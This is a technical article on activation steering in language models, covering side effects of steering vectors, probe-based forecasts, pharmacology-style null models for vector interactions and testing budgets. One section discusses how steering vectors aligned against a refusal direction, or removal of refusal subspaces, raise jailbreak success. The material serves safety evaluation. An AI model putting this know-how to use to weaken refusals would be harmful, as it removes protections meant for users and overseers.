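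One possible reason for these failures is that a single direction is too simple a description of a behaviour. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) used a plane for each behaviour instead. Their main experiment covered five kinds of request that models refuse, such as requests for pirated material or help with scams. They removed the plane for one kind from the activations and measured how the model's preference for refusing the other kinds changed.

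Pairs whose planes overlapped more were more likely to affect each other, but overlap did not reliably predict how strongly. Some pairs with high overlap had weak effects, and some with low overlap had strong ones. The strongest effects occurred mainly when the planes overlapped and the removed plane also lay close to the directions that track the model's decision to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusal of sexual and harmful requests, but removing the planes for those requests had little effect on refusal of deceptive ones. Planes for different behaviours can differ in how close they lie to the refusal directions, which could help explain this asymmetry.

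These results may not apply directly to ordinary steering. Sharma and colleagues removed planes instead of adding vectors, and their five behaviours are all forms of refusal, which are probably more entangled than, say, conciseness and empathy. They also calculated overlap after taking out the signal common to all refusals, but the planes they removed still contained it, so some of the effects must have come from a component that the overlap score leaves out. The relationship also varied among larger models, with a correlation of about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B, 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B and a different trend in Mistral-Small-24B.

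### The dispute over refusal

If cosine similarity worked for only one behaviour, refusal would be the most useful. Two studies disagree about whether it does.

Li and colleagues attribute the changes in jailbreak success to overlap between their trait vectors and a refusal direction. They calculated the cosine between each of the nine vectors and the refusal direction, then compared it with how fast the attack success rate changed as steering strength rose. For a jailbreak that dictates the opening sentence of the answer, the cosine explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors pointing against the refusal direction and less often with vectors pointing along it.

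Ong and colleagues did the same kind of comparison with about 50 vectors per model. The correlation between overlap with refusal and change in refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models, whereas it would be positive if overlap predicted the changes. The confidence intervals all include zero, and none extends above 0.19, so there may be a weak positive relationship but not a strong one.

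Neither the choice of model nor the use of jailbreaks can explain the disagreement. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, and in Li and colleagues' data for that model, the cosine still explained 92 per cent of the variance on plain harmful requests, although the changes were small.

The two studies probably used different refusal directions. Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, and chose the layer where the resulting direction best controlled refusal. This direction may also encode whether a request is harmful. Ong and colleagues appear to have used their own steering vector for strict refusal, built from prompts that express or suppress that behaviour. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a third method, comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, to reduce the influence of harmful content. The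 same steering vector could have a different cosine similarity with each of these directions.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests. Ong and colleagues averaged a refusal score over all six prompt sets, which can hide a change that appears only on borderline requests. Their rubric also gives a high score to answers with heavy caveats, so a vector that makes the model wordier could raise the score without making the model safer.

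The choice of vectors may also matter. With only nine vectors, a few that point strongly along or against refusal can produce a very high correlation. Ong and colleagues mostly used vectors for everyday behaviours, many of which may be too weakly connected to refusal for any relationship to show.

A follow-up test by Li and colleagues suggests that overlap with their refusal direction only partly explains the change in attack success. When they subtracted the refusal component from each vector and steered again, the average change shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may restore what they removed. On either explanation, a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is zero could still weaken refusal.

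A direct test would compare both sets of vectors with both refusal directions in Qwen2.5-7B and score the results using both scoring methods. For now, a strongly negative cosine is a good reason to run the jailbreak test early, but the test shouldn't be skipped just because the cosine is near zero.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Cosine similarity ignores what later layers do to a vector. It also assumes that the direction that produces a behaviour is the one that reveals it in the activations. Ong and colleagues designed a forecast that makes neither assumption and needs only unsteered text, between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model. It has three steps:

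1. **Fit a probe for each behaviour.** The judge scores every answer on all 67 behaviours. For each behaviour j, a linear probe rⱼ learns to estimate the score from the activation four or five layers after the point where steering would take place.
2. **Fit a map between the layers.** A matrix W learns to estimate the later activation from the earlier one.
3. **Combine them.** Wvᵢ is an estimate of what the steering vector for behaviour i becomes by the later layer. Its inner product with the probe is the forecast:

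M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

A positive forecast means steering towards behaviour i should raise behaviour j. The forecast can change if i and j are swapped, because it uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, which suggests that adding either vector should also raise the other trait. Now suppose W turns any (a, b) into (a − b, 0.5a + b), the probe for thoroughness reads the first number, and the probe for disclosure reads the second.

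| Steered behaviour | Vector | After the map | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.1) | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Steering towards thoroughness raises disclosure, but steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness, as in Gemma-3-4B. Without the map, the probe would have given 0.6 instead of −0.2, which has the wrong sign. The forecasts are not in judge points, so only their signs and order are meaningful.

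### How accurate the forecast is

Ong and colleagues tested the method on new vectors by comparing the predicted order of each vector's side effects with the measured order. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
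| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Steering vectors and unsteered activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector's side effects | Side effects already measured for other vectors | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | A repeat of the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

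The forecast predicts side effects better than cosine similarity does, but far less accurately than the data would allow. Across the full set of 67 behaviours, its correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30. A laboratory that has already measured many vectors on the same model would get better predictions by looking up the results for the most similar one.

Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues also steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activation instead of the map's estimate. With the real change, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, so a perfect map would have helped noticeably only on Gemma-3-12B. A probe learns which activations accompany a behaviour in ordinary text, but steering can produce activations that ordinary text does not.

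The forecast got the sign right in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases among the tenth of predictions with the largest forecast effects. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50 to 58 per cent. Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well on its own strongest predictions, at 66, 75 and 67 per cent, and the differences could easily be chance. The forecast's clearer advantage in predicting signs is that it covers more behaviours. Cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for the measured behaviour, which 15 to 20 of the 67 behaviours lacked, while the forecast needs only a probe.

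The forecast is worse at predicting which side effects will be large. Only 25 to 34 per cent of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each vector had side effects among the largest tenth. Choosing the five behaviours that other vectors had changed most on average raised this to between 42 and 54 per cent. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour explains 5 to 15 per cent. On Gemma-3-4B, for instance, six of the nine largest side effects were changes in initiative or the use of examples.

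### Using a forecast to order the tests

Cutting the panel down to the behaviours with large forecasts would be risky. A tester who measured only the half of the side effects with the largest forecasts would miss 31 to 38 per cent of the side effects that are actually large, compared with 50 per cent if they chose half at random.

A forecast is more useful for deciding what to test first. The company with the conciseness vector could fit the probes and the map once for its model, and forecasting for each new vector would then take almost no computation. It could start by testing the behaviours with the strongest forecasts and those that most vectors are known to change. If one of these results rules the vector out, the company can skip the rest of the panel. A strong forecast for a behaviour outside the panel would be a reason to add that behaviour.

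The company could also use the map to choose between candidate vectors. The length of Wv had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with a vector's total side effects on the three models. These correlations are partly due to Ong and colleagues testing the vectors at different strengths. After adjusting for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

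The order of testing matters most for tests that need their own prompts, such as mathematics and refusal under jailbreaks. Ong and colleagues did not try to predict the results of either, so the company should run both tests on any vector it plans to release.

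## Defining and testing an interaction between vectors

The company with the conciseness vector might also want a warmer assistant and add a second vector for that. Tests of each vector alone do not show what the two will do together. There are three separate things to check:

- **Intended effects.** Does either vector make the other less effective?
- **Side effects.** Does the pair cause harm that neither vector causes alone?
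- **Breakdown.** Does the text fall apart at strengths that each vector could reach safely alone?

A pair of vectors can be unacceptable even if they do not interact. Suppose the assistant gives a needed warning 90 per cent of the time, and the company will accept a drop of up to 5 points. The conciseness vector lowers the rate by 4 points and the warmth vector lowers it by 3, so each passes alone. If their effects add, the pair lowers the rate by 7 points and fails. Similarly, two drug doses may have no significant effect alone but a significant effect together, which drug researchers often treat as proof of synergy. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, reject this reasoning because the effect of a combination that just reaches significance may hardly differ from the effects of drugs that just miss it.

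The tester therefore has to check the pair itself against the loss limit. A test for interaction instead shows whether the tester could have predicted the pair's result from the results for each vector alone. If such predictions are usually accurate, a company with dozens of vectors can skip testing most of the pairs.

### Four null models

Calling a joint effect an interaction requires a null model, a rule that predicts what the two vectors would do together if they did not interact. Let E₁ and E₂ be the effects of the two vectors alone, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect). The last column uses the single-drug effects from an example by Foucquier and Guedj.

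| Null model | Predicted joint effect | With E₁ = 0.30 and E₂ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single agent | The larger of E₁ and E₂ | 0.30 |
| Effect addition | E₁ + E₂ | 0.50 |
| Bliss independence | E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂ | 0.44 |
| Loewe additivity | The effect at which d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1 | Depends on the curves |

A joint effect above the prediction is synergy, and one below it is antagonism. In the original example, the pair had an effect of 0.65, which is synergy under the first three models. An effect of 0.40 would have been synergy under highest single agent but antagonism under the next two models.

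Bliss independence, which dates from a 1939 paper on poisons, treats effects as probabilities. If one poison kills 30 per cent of a population and another independently kills 20 per cent of the survivors, together they kill 30 + 14, or 44 per cent.

Loewe additivity compares doses instead of effects. It uses the sum d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂, which pharmacologists call the combination index. d₁ and d₂ are the strengths of the two vectors in the pair, and D₁ and D₂ are the strengths at which each vector alone would produce the same effect as the pair. If an effect takes 10 units of one vector or 20 of the other, then 5 units of the first with 10 of the second should also produce it, because 5/10 + 10/20 = 1. An index below 1 means the pair produced the effect at lower strengths than expected, which is synergy, and an index above 1 means antagonism.

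Highest single agent is a poor test for interactions because two effects that merely add will exceed it. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models judge people with more than one minority identity, shows how misleading the test can be when the outcome has several dimensions. In its example, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman is then 5 points from the reference (√(3² + 4²)), further than either identity alone would put her, even though the two effects don't interact.

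Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets without any interactions, each with 738 subgroups. The usual rule, which flags a subgroup that lies further out than each of its parts, produced an average of 66.1 false alarms per dataset. Their method, which measures the distance from the sum of the parts, produced an average of 0.09. Some of the difference comes from the significance tests, because the usual test compares the data with shuffled data in which identity has no effect. But when they used a suitable test for both methods and added real interactions to the data, the usual rule found 32 per cent of them and their method found 84 per cent.

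A steering test can fall into the same trap by condensing a whole panel into one number, such as the root mean square that Siu and colleagues used. If one vector changes only warnings and the other changes only flattery, the pair will score worse than either vector without interacting. It is safer to calculate the interaction separately for each behaviour:

I = s₁₂ − s₁ − s₂ + s₀

Here s₀ is the unsteered score, s₁ and s₂ are the scores with each vector alone, and s₁₂ is the score with both. The contrast measures how far the combined effect of the two vectors departs from the sum of their separate effects. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) uses it to check whether generative models have learned real interactions.

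The choice of null model often matters less for steering than for drugs. If the warmth vector alone has no effect on answer length, all four null models predict that applying both vectors will make answers exactly as concise as applying the conciseness vector alone. If the warmth vector makes answers longer, its effect on conciseness is negative. Bliss independence does not allow for negative effects, and Loewe additivity fails too, because no amount of the warmth vector would make answers concise. Effect addition still works, so it is the most practical default.

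It is also what steering researchers have used so far. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), for example, compares the combined effect of pairs of steering directions with the sum of their separate effects over a 9 × 9 grid of strengths. No published steering study appears to have used Loewe additivity or Bliss independence. Pinto, who borrows the most from pharmacology, tested vectors one at a time.

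### A vector combined with itself

Pharmacologists check null models with a thought experiment called the sham combination, in which someone unknowingly combines a drug with itself. Under a good null model, this combination should show no interaction. The sham combination is exact for steering vectors, because adding v twice at strength 2 is the same operation as adding it once at strength 4.

Suppose the vector's dose-response curve is

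E(d) = d²/(d² + 16)

A vector has an effect of 0.20 at a strength of 2 and 0.50 at a strength of 4. For two doses of 2, effect addition predicts 0.40 and Bliss independence predicts 0.36. The two doses add up to a strength of 4, so the actual effect is 0.50, and by both definitions the vector has synergy with itself. Under Loewe additivity there is no synergy, because the vector alone needs a strength of 4 to reach 0.50, and 2/4 + 2/4 = 1.

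At higher strengths the errors reverse direction. A strength of 8 gives 0.80, and 16 gives 0.94. For two doses of 8, effect addition predicts an impossible 1.60 and Bliss predicts 0.96. Both predictions are above 0.94, so the result is wrongly classed as antagonism under either method.

The error also depends on how steep the curve is. In each row below, one dose has an effect of 0.20, so Bliss predicts 0.36 for two doses.

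| Shape of the curve | Actual effect of two doses | Verdict under Bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, d/(d + 8) | 0.33 | Antagonism |
| Exponential, 1 − e^(−kd) | 0.36 | No interaction |
| Steep, d²/(d² + 16) | 0.50 | Synergy |

*A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* reports the same bias in simulated drug pairs. *Bliss and Loewe interaction analyses of clinically relevant drug combinations* explains why the two models agree in the middle row. Two drugs with exponential curves can act independently and still behave like diluted versions of each other.

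*Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* defends Bliss against the sham-combination objection on the grounds that nobody splits one drug into two doses in practice. That defence is weaker for steering, where two vectors, such as those for warmth and empathy, could point in nearly the same direction. The paper also objects that Loewe would find no interaction between two drugs with identical dose-response curves, even if cells died only when both drugs had hit their separate targets. This seems mistaken, because identical curves determine only the effect that Loewe predicts. If the pair killed more cells than predicted, that would count as synergy under Loewe.

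*The many dimensions of combination therapy* raises a better objection, arguing that the two models make different assumptions about where drugs act and so complement each other. The sham combination shows that Bliss is wrong for two drugs with the same target, but not that it is wrong for drugs with separate targets. But choosing a model this way requires knowing the drugs' mechanisms, and Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, advise against it because the assumed mechanisms are often wrong. Even less is known about the mechanisms of steering vectors.

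The choice of scoring method often changes the result. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (Asiaee, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on 391,652 drug-combination experiments. In 21 to 34 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of methods, the combination was synergistic under one and antagonistic under the other. Loewe scores also require a fitted curve for each drug, and in a separate comparison they could not be calculated for 20.9 per cent of experiments.

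A committee met in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 to settle the dispute between the models. It agreed only that researchers should say which one they had used. Tang and colleagues note that researchers have since tended to favour whichever model predicts the smaller effect, because that makes synergy easier to find. They suggest calling synergy strong only if the combination's effect exceeds both predictions.

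A steering tester should choose the null model before seeing the results, and can use the sham combination to check how far to trust it. This check needs no new experiments if the tester already has a full curve for each vector. In the example above, effect addition was wrong by 0.10 at a strength of 2, so a deviation of 0.10 between two different vectors with similar curves would be weak evidence of an interaction. Some drug researchers use the spread of scores from drugs combined with themselves to set their thresholds for Bliss.

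### Probabilities and log-odds

An interaction can also appear or vanish when the tester changes the scale. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 10 per cent of conversations. Vector A raises this to 25 per cent, vector B to 40 per cent, and both together to 67 per cent. On the probability scale, A adds 15 points and B adds 30, so effect addition predicts 55 per cent. The combined rate is 12 points higher than predicted, which looks like synergy.

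Now take the odds, the chance that the model asks divided by the chance that it does not:

| Steering | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1/9 |
| A | 25% | 1/3 |
| B | 40% | 2/3 |
| A and B | 67% | 2 |

Vector A multiplies the odds by 3, B multiplies them by 6, and the pair multiplies them by 18. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the vectors do not interact on the log-odds scale. If the pair had reached a probability of only 60 per cent, the result would have been synergy in probabilities and antagonism in log-odds. Gijsen and colleagues point out that Bliss independence is also effect addition, on a third scale, the logarithm of 1 − E.

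Asiaee and colleagues use log-odds for drug data but say that no scale is always correct, and they recommend reporting results on two when in doubt. For steering, the choice can depend on the question being asked. A language model computes raw scores and then converts them into probabilities, and a fixed change in a score moves the probability most near 50 per cent and least near 0 or 100. Log-odds therefore suit testing whether two vectors interfere inside the model. Probabilities are better for judging harm, since 12 extra harmful answers in every 100 matter to users regardless of the log-odds.

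Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. For example, if vector A makes clarifying questions more common on its own but less common when vector B is present, the reversal will appear on every such scale.

Rounding can also make vectors seem to interact when they don't. Suppose the unsteered score is 2.0 and each vector adds 0.4, so the true scores with A, B and both are 2.4, 2.4 and 2.8. A judge that gives only whole numbers would report 2, 2 and 3. Neither vector would seem to do anything alone, but the pair would seem to add a full point. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers in their interaction-free datasets, every method gave more false alarms. Using the judge's expected score, as Ong and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

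### More vectors make a larger push

Adding a second vector usually increases the total push on the activations, which could explain a loss on its own. For two vectors v and w with an angle θ between them, the length of the sum is

‖v + w‖ = √(‖v‖² + ‖w‖² + 2‖v‖‖w‖ cos θ)

When two steering vectors have the same length, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either one if they are at right angles, and 1.73 times as long if their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the model's text breaks down when both are added, any other vector as long as the sum might have had the same effect.

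To control for the extra push of a second vector, researchers can replace it with a random vector of the same length. This is a fairer comparison than shrinking the pair to the length of one vector, which would weaken the intended effects of both. In an invented example, the conciseness score rises by 45 points with the conciseness vector alone, by 43 with a random vector added, and by 33 with the warmth vector added. The warmth vector therefore reduces the gain by 12 points, of which about 2 are due to the extra push and the other 10 to the warmth vector's particular direction.

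Normalisation makes some loss of alignment with the first vector likely even when the second is a random direction, but the loss should be small at ordinary strengths. If each vector is perpendicular to the activation and has a relative strength of 0.20, adding the second lowers the alignment with the first by 2 per cent. A much larger drop at that strength would need another explanation.

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every real vector, so it is a poor match for a second vector that overlaps with the first. For two vectors scaled to length 1 with a cosine of c, the tester can build a control with the same overlap:

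w′ = c v + √(1 − c²) r

Here r is a random direction perpendicular to v, also of length 1. At c = 0.5 the control is 0.5v + 0.87r. It strengthens v exactly as much as the second vector does, so any remaining difference between their effects must come from the rest of the second vector. Several random directions are better than one, since some disturb the output more than others.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used a similar control with prompts. They planted cues to a user's race, gender or age in conversations and measured how much a model's film recommendations changed. Conversations that combined two kinds of cue contained two cues of each kind. In the controls, they replaced one kind with neutral remarks, so the conversation still had two cues of the other kind and stayed the same length.

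The change with both kinds of cue was 28 to 38 per cent smaller than the sum of the separate changes. This does not necessarily show an interaction, because the score was a distance between two lists of films and could not be negative. Incidental changes to the list would therefore count twice in the sum but only once in the combination. Yan and colleagues also measured the share of films that matched a stereotype, which could rise or fall. On that measure, only 12 interaction contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Tests of whether steering effects add should likewise use scores that can be positive or negative.

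Loewe additivity can also be misleading for breakdown because of the combined vector's length, even though a rule about doses seems suited to it. Suppose each vector alone breaks the text at a strength of 1, and breakdown depends only on the length of the combined vector. Two perpendicular vectors would then break the text at a strength of 0.71 each, giving a combination index of 1.41. This counts as antagonism under Loewe additivity, although the vectors don't interact.

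If the pair broke the text at 0.60 each, the index would be 1.20, which counts as antagonism under Loewe's model, even though the text would have broken down sooner than the length of the combined push can explain. Loewe's prediction of 0.50 each holds only if the two vectors point the same way. The control with a random direction gives a better baseline because it has the right geometry.

### Vectors at different layers

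Adding two vectors, v and w, at the same layer is equivalent to adding the single vector v + w. The order therefore makes no difference, and any interaction must come from how later layers respond to the sum. The film recommendations illustrate how complicated that response can be. The combined cues changed the activations inside the model by roughly the sum of their separate changes, but the change in output was not the sum of the separate output changes.

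When two vectors are added at different layers, the earlier one changes the activations that the later one is added to. Suppose the company adds the conciseness vector at layer 10 and the warmth vector at layer 16. Layers 11 to 16 process the conciseness vector first, and may rotate it, amplify it or partly cancel it. The cosine between the two original vectors is then a poor measure of how much they overlap at layer 16. To measure the overlap directly, the tester can run the model with only the conciseness vector switched on, subtract the unsteered activation at layer 16 from the steered one, and compare the difference with the warmth vector. Swapping the layers creates a different pair, which needs its own test.

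Moving a vector to another layer also changes its strength relative to the activations. Bodin and colleagues set their scale of strengths at one layer but steered three layers later, where activations were longer. To compensate, they multiplied each strength by the ratio of the median activation lengths at the two layers, which was 1.36 in Tülu-3-8B and 1.14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without this correction, the vector in Tülu would have been about a quarter weaker relative to the activations, and a tester could have mistaken the loss for an effect of the other vector.

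Some evidence suggests that layers can reinforce each other. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) ran OLMo-2 models on a question, such as whether a named animal can fly, without its instruction. They then copied in activations from a run that included the instruction. Copying from two layers together often produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from copying each layer alone.

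The measurement scale could explain part of this. One of their measures was the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, which rises by 0.25 when the answer moves from fourth place to second but by 0.5 when it moves from second to first. However, they saw the same pattern in the model's raw scores, where this explanation does not apply. Copying replaces an activation, while steering adds to it, so the result is a reason to test for interactions when steering at several layers but does not show that they will occur.

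### The cost of testing every pair

Ong and colleagues had 52 working vectors for Gemma-3-4B, which make 52 × 51/2 = 1,326 pairs. A test of one pair with their design, using five strengths of each vector, four samples and 96 prompts, would take

5 × 5 × 4 × 96 = 9,600 texts

Testing all the pairs would take about 12.7 million texts, roughly 100 times as many as the single-vector study, and about 20,000 GPU-hours for one small model at the same speed. *SynergyFinder Plus* gives the null-model formulas for three or more drugs, but 52 vectors make 22,100 groups of three to test.

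If zero is one of the five strengths, the single-vector tests have already covered nine of the 25 cells in the grid, because those cells contain one vector or none. That leaves 16 cells to test, or 6,144 texts per pair. Testing only one strength of each vector reduces this to 384 texts per pair, or about 510,000 for all pairs.

A test at one strength is enough for the interaction contrast, but Loewe additivity needs dose-response curves. Foucquier and Guedj cite a minimum of three doses of each drug for demonstrating synergy, and Asiaee and colleagues recommend a grid of at least 4 × 4 doses. If only one strength can be tested, a medium one is the best choice. According to Asiaee and colleagues, drug interactions are clearest at intermediate doses, because weak doses do too little and strong ones leave no room for a further effect.

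Interactions are also harder to detect than side effects. Measuring a side effect means comparing two averages, while the interaction contrast combines four, each with its own sampling noise. If the noise is similar in all four, the contrast requires twice as many prompts for the same precision. Detecting an interaction half the size of a side effect would take eight times as many prompts as detecting the side effect. A single-strength screen with 96 prompts will therefore detect only the larger interactions.

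### How drug developers choose combinations

Drug developers cannot test every combination either. The *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), shared by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), states this and tells companies to select combinations by mechanism. It says a company should study a new drug both as an "object", which other drugs affect, and as a "precipitant", which affects other drugs.

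The company identifies which enzymes remove the drug from the body to assess it as an object. If an enzyme is responsible for at least 25 per cent of the removal, the company generally needs to do a study in people. To assess the drug as a precipitant, the company tests in the laboratory whether it blocks the main enzymes. The company can usually rule out one common kind of blocking if the drug's inhibition constant is more than 50 times the peak blood concentration of drug not bound to proteins. These laboratory screens are cautious, and *Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations* (2025) lists overestimated risk among the industry's difficulties with the guidance.

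If the laboratory results don't rule out a risk, the company tests the drug in people together with an "index drug", which has a strong and well-understood effect on the enzyme. This combination should produce the largest interaction that the enzyme can cause. If a strong blocker of the enzyme does not change the level of the new drug, the company can generally assume that weaker blockers won't either, so it doesn't need to test each one. The company may also test drugs that patients are likely to take at the same time, though those results are harder to extend to other drugs.

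To interpret a result, the company needs a "no-effect boundary", which works like the margin in an equivalence test. The EMA prefers boundaries based on how a drug's benefits and harms change with its concentration, and considers the usual boundary of 80 to 125 per cent too strict for most drugs.

### Choosing pairs of vectors

In steering, the nearest substitute for an enzyme whose role in an interaction is already understood is the cross-effect matrix. Selecting vectors only because they change the same behaviour would include almost every pair. On Gemma-3-4B, an average vector changed about 22 of the 66 other behaviours, so two unrelated vectors would share about seven by chance. The rule has to be narrower, for instance that both vectors weaken the same safety behaviour and their combined losses come close to the limit.

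For 52 vectors, a selection could work like this:

1. **Test every pair that the company plans to use together.** This is the most important group, however harmless the pairs look.
2. **Add pairs with a shared risk.** These are pairs whose separate losses would add up to most of the limit on a safety behaviour, or in which one vector works against the other's intended effect. A high cosine is a reason to add a pair, but a low one is no reason to drop it.
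3. **Test all the vectors against five index vectors.** Good choices would be vectors with strong and varied side effects, such as the one for initiative. This makes 245 pairs.
4. **Test 60 of the remaining pairs at random.** This shows how much the other rules miss.

The index vectors are the weakest part of the plan. An index drug can stand in for others because it acts on a known enzyme, but no one knows which mechanism an initiative vector represents. Drug developers have a similar problem with transporters, the proteins that carry drugs in and out of cells. The EMA lists no index drugs for transporters, mainly because the available drugs are not selective enough, and it warns that results are hard to extend to other combinations. Finding no interactions with five index vectors would therefore be mildly reassuring about other pairs, but the company would still need to test any pair it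 plans to use.

Even if none of the 60 randomly sampled pairs shows an interaction large enough to detect, almost 5 per cent of the untested pairs, or about 50, could still have one.

Suppose the first two rules add 40 pairs, for a total of 345. Testing each pair at one strength takes about 132,000 texts. Combining each of the 52 vectors with five random directions takes another 100,000, and a full grid for the 20 most worrying pairs takes 123,000. The total is about 355,000 texts, less than 3 per cent of the full screen. Testing every pair on 12 panel items would mean more than 4,000 interaction tests, so the tester would again have to limit false discoveries and confirm the important results on new prompts.

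## What happens when vectors are combined

Early experiments on combining steering vectors gave conflicting results. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy and myopia (a preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later). It merged the five into a single vector in eight ways, by taking their sum or average, with or without scaling each vector to its own best strength, and then adding or subtracting the result.

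The merged vectors substantially shifted only one of the five behaviours, myopia, in the intended direction. They generally moved opposition to immigration the wrong way, and some made the model give the same answer to almost every question. Adding each vector at a separate layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking then shifted about as much as they did with a single vector, and next-token accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points at a strength of 1. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weaker and less reliable. The sycophancy vector had done almost nothing even when used alone.

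Van der Weij and colleagues concluded that adding vectors at separate layers was more promising than merging them into one vector. But the two approaches also differed in strength. Averaging five vectors leaves each at a fifth of its strength, so weak effects are expected, while summing them produces a much larger change. The researchers also tried 81 strengths with separate layers but only eight versions of the merged vector. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) later combined two formatting instructions successfully at separate layers, though only in one model and on a small set of prompts.

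### All pairs of 19 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested many more combinations. They built vectors for 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, including conscientiousness, sarcasm and anger, and steered the model with each of the 171 possible pairs. Both vectors went in at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and Zeng and colleagues compared the score with the trait's maximum under its own vector alone. They used three labels:

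- **Constructive:** both traits scored at least 50, and neither fell by more than 20 points.
- **Dominant:** one trait scored at least 50, while the other fell by more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits fell by more than 20 points.

These rules do not give every pair exactly one label. If both traits fell from 90 to 60, the pair would count as both dominant and destructive. If one trait reached only 40 with its own vector and 35 in the pair, while the other stayed high, no label would apply. The counts near the boundaries therefore depend on choices that the rules do not specify.

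Zeng and colleagues also sorted the traits by how the model behaves without steering. Three were defaults, meaning they scored at least 70 unsteered and gained little from their vectors. The other 16 scored lower unsteered and rose by at least 10 points when steered.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
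| One default, one not | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| No defaults | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All | 64 | 67 | 40 | – |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model does not show by default. Zeng and colleagues conclude that destructive interference occurs mostly where the model is easiest to manipulate, and that default traits act as anchors.

The scoring produces much of this pattern by itself. Suppose a default trait scores 80 without steering and 85 with its vector. If a second vector cancels the first one's effect, the score falls by 5 points, less than the 20 needed. A trait that rises from 20 to 85 would then lose 65 points. A default trait usually has to drop below its unsteered level to lose more than 20 points. Comparing each pair with the unsteered score as well, as the interaction contrast does, would remove this imbalance.

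### Could an overdose explain the failures?

Zeng and colleagues tested single vectors at strengths up to 2.5, so every pair made a larger push than most of the single vectors had. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.24 in destructive pairs, 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant pairs. For vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.24 makes the sum 1.57 times as long as either vector. The average destructive pair therefore pushed about as hard as a single vector at a strength of 3.9, well above the tested range.

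The examples fit this explanation fairly well. Anger and evil formed a destructive pair, as did evil and sarcasm. A text can easily show both traits in either pair, so a clash of meaning is unlikely to be why both disappeared. The model may also have refused to answer because it was pushed hard towards evil, and a refusal would score low on both traits.

The pairs with one default trait are evidence against a simple overdose, because they used the same strengths and the default trait still survived in all 48. The output was presumably readable, since broken text would be unlikely to score well for conscientiousness. However, Zeng and colleagues did not scale the vectors to a common length, and the vectors for default traits may have been shorter. The difference in average cosine is also too small to explain much, because a constructive pair with the average cosine of 0.13 would still produce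 a combined push 1.50 times as long as one vector.

Zeng and colleagues ran no random controls and kept only one record per pair. Three further tests would help to separate an overdose from real interference:

1. **Run each vector alone at 3.9.** This takes only 19 runs. If a trait's score already collapses, the second vector is not needed to explain the failure.
2. **Replace the second vector with a random one** of the same length and with the same overlap, to control for the extra push.
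3. **Run the pair at 1.6 each.** With a cosine of 0.24, the combined push is then as long as one vector at 2.5. The fair comparison is with each vector alone at 1.6.

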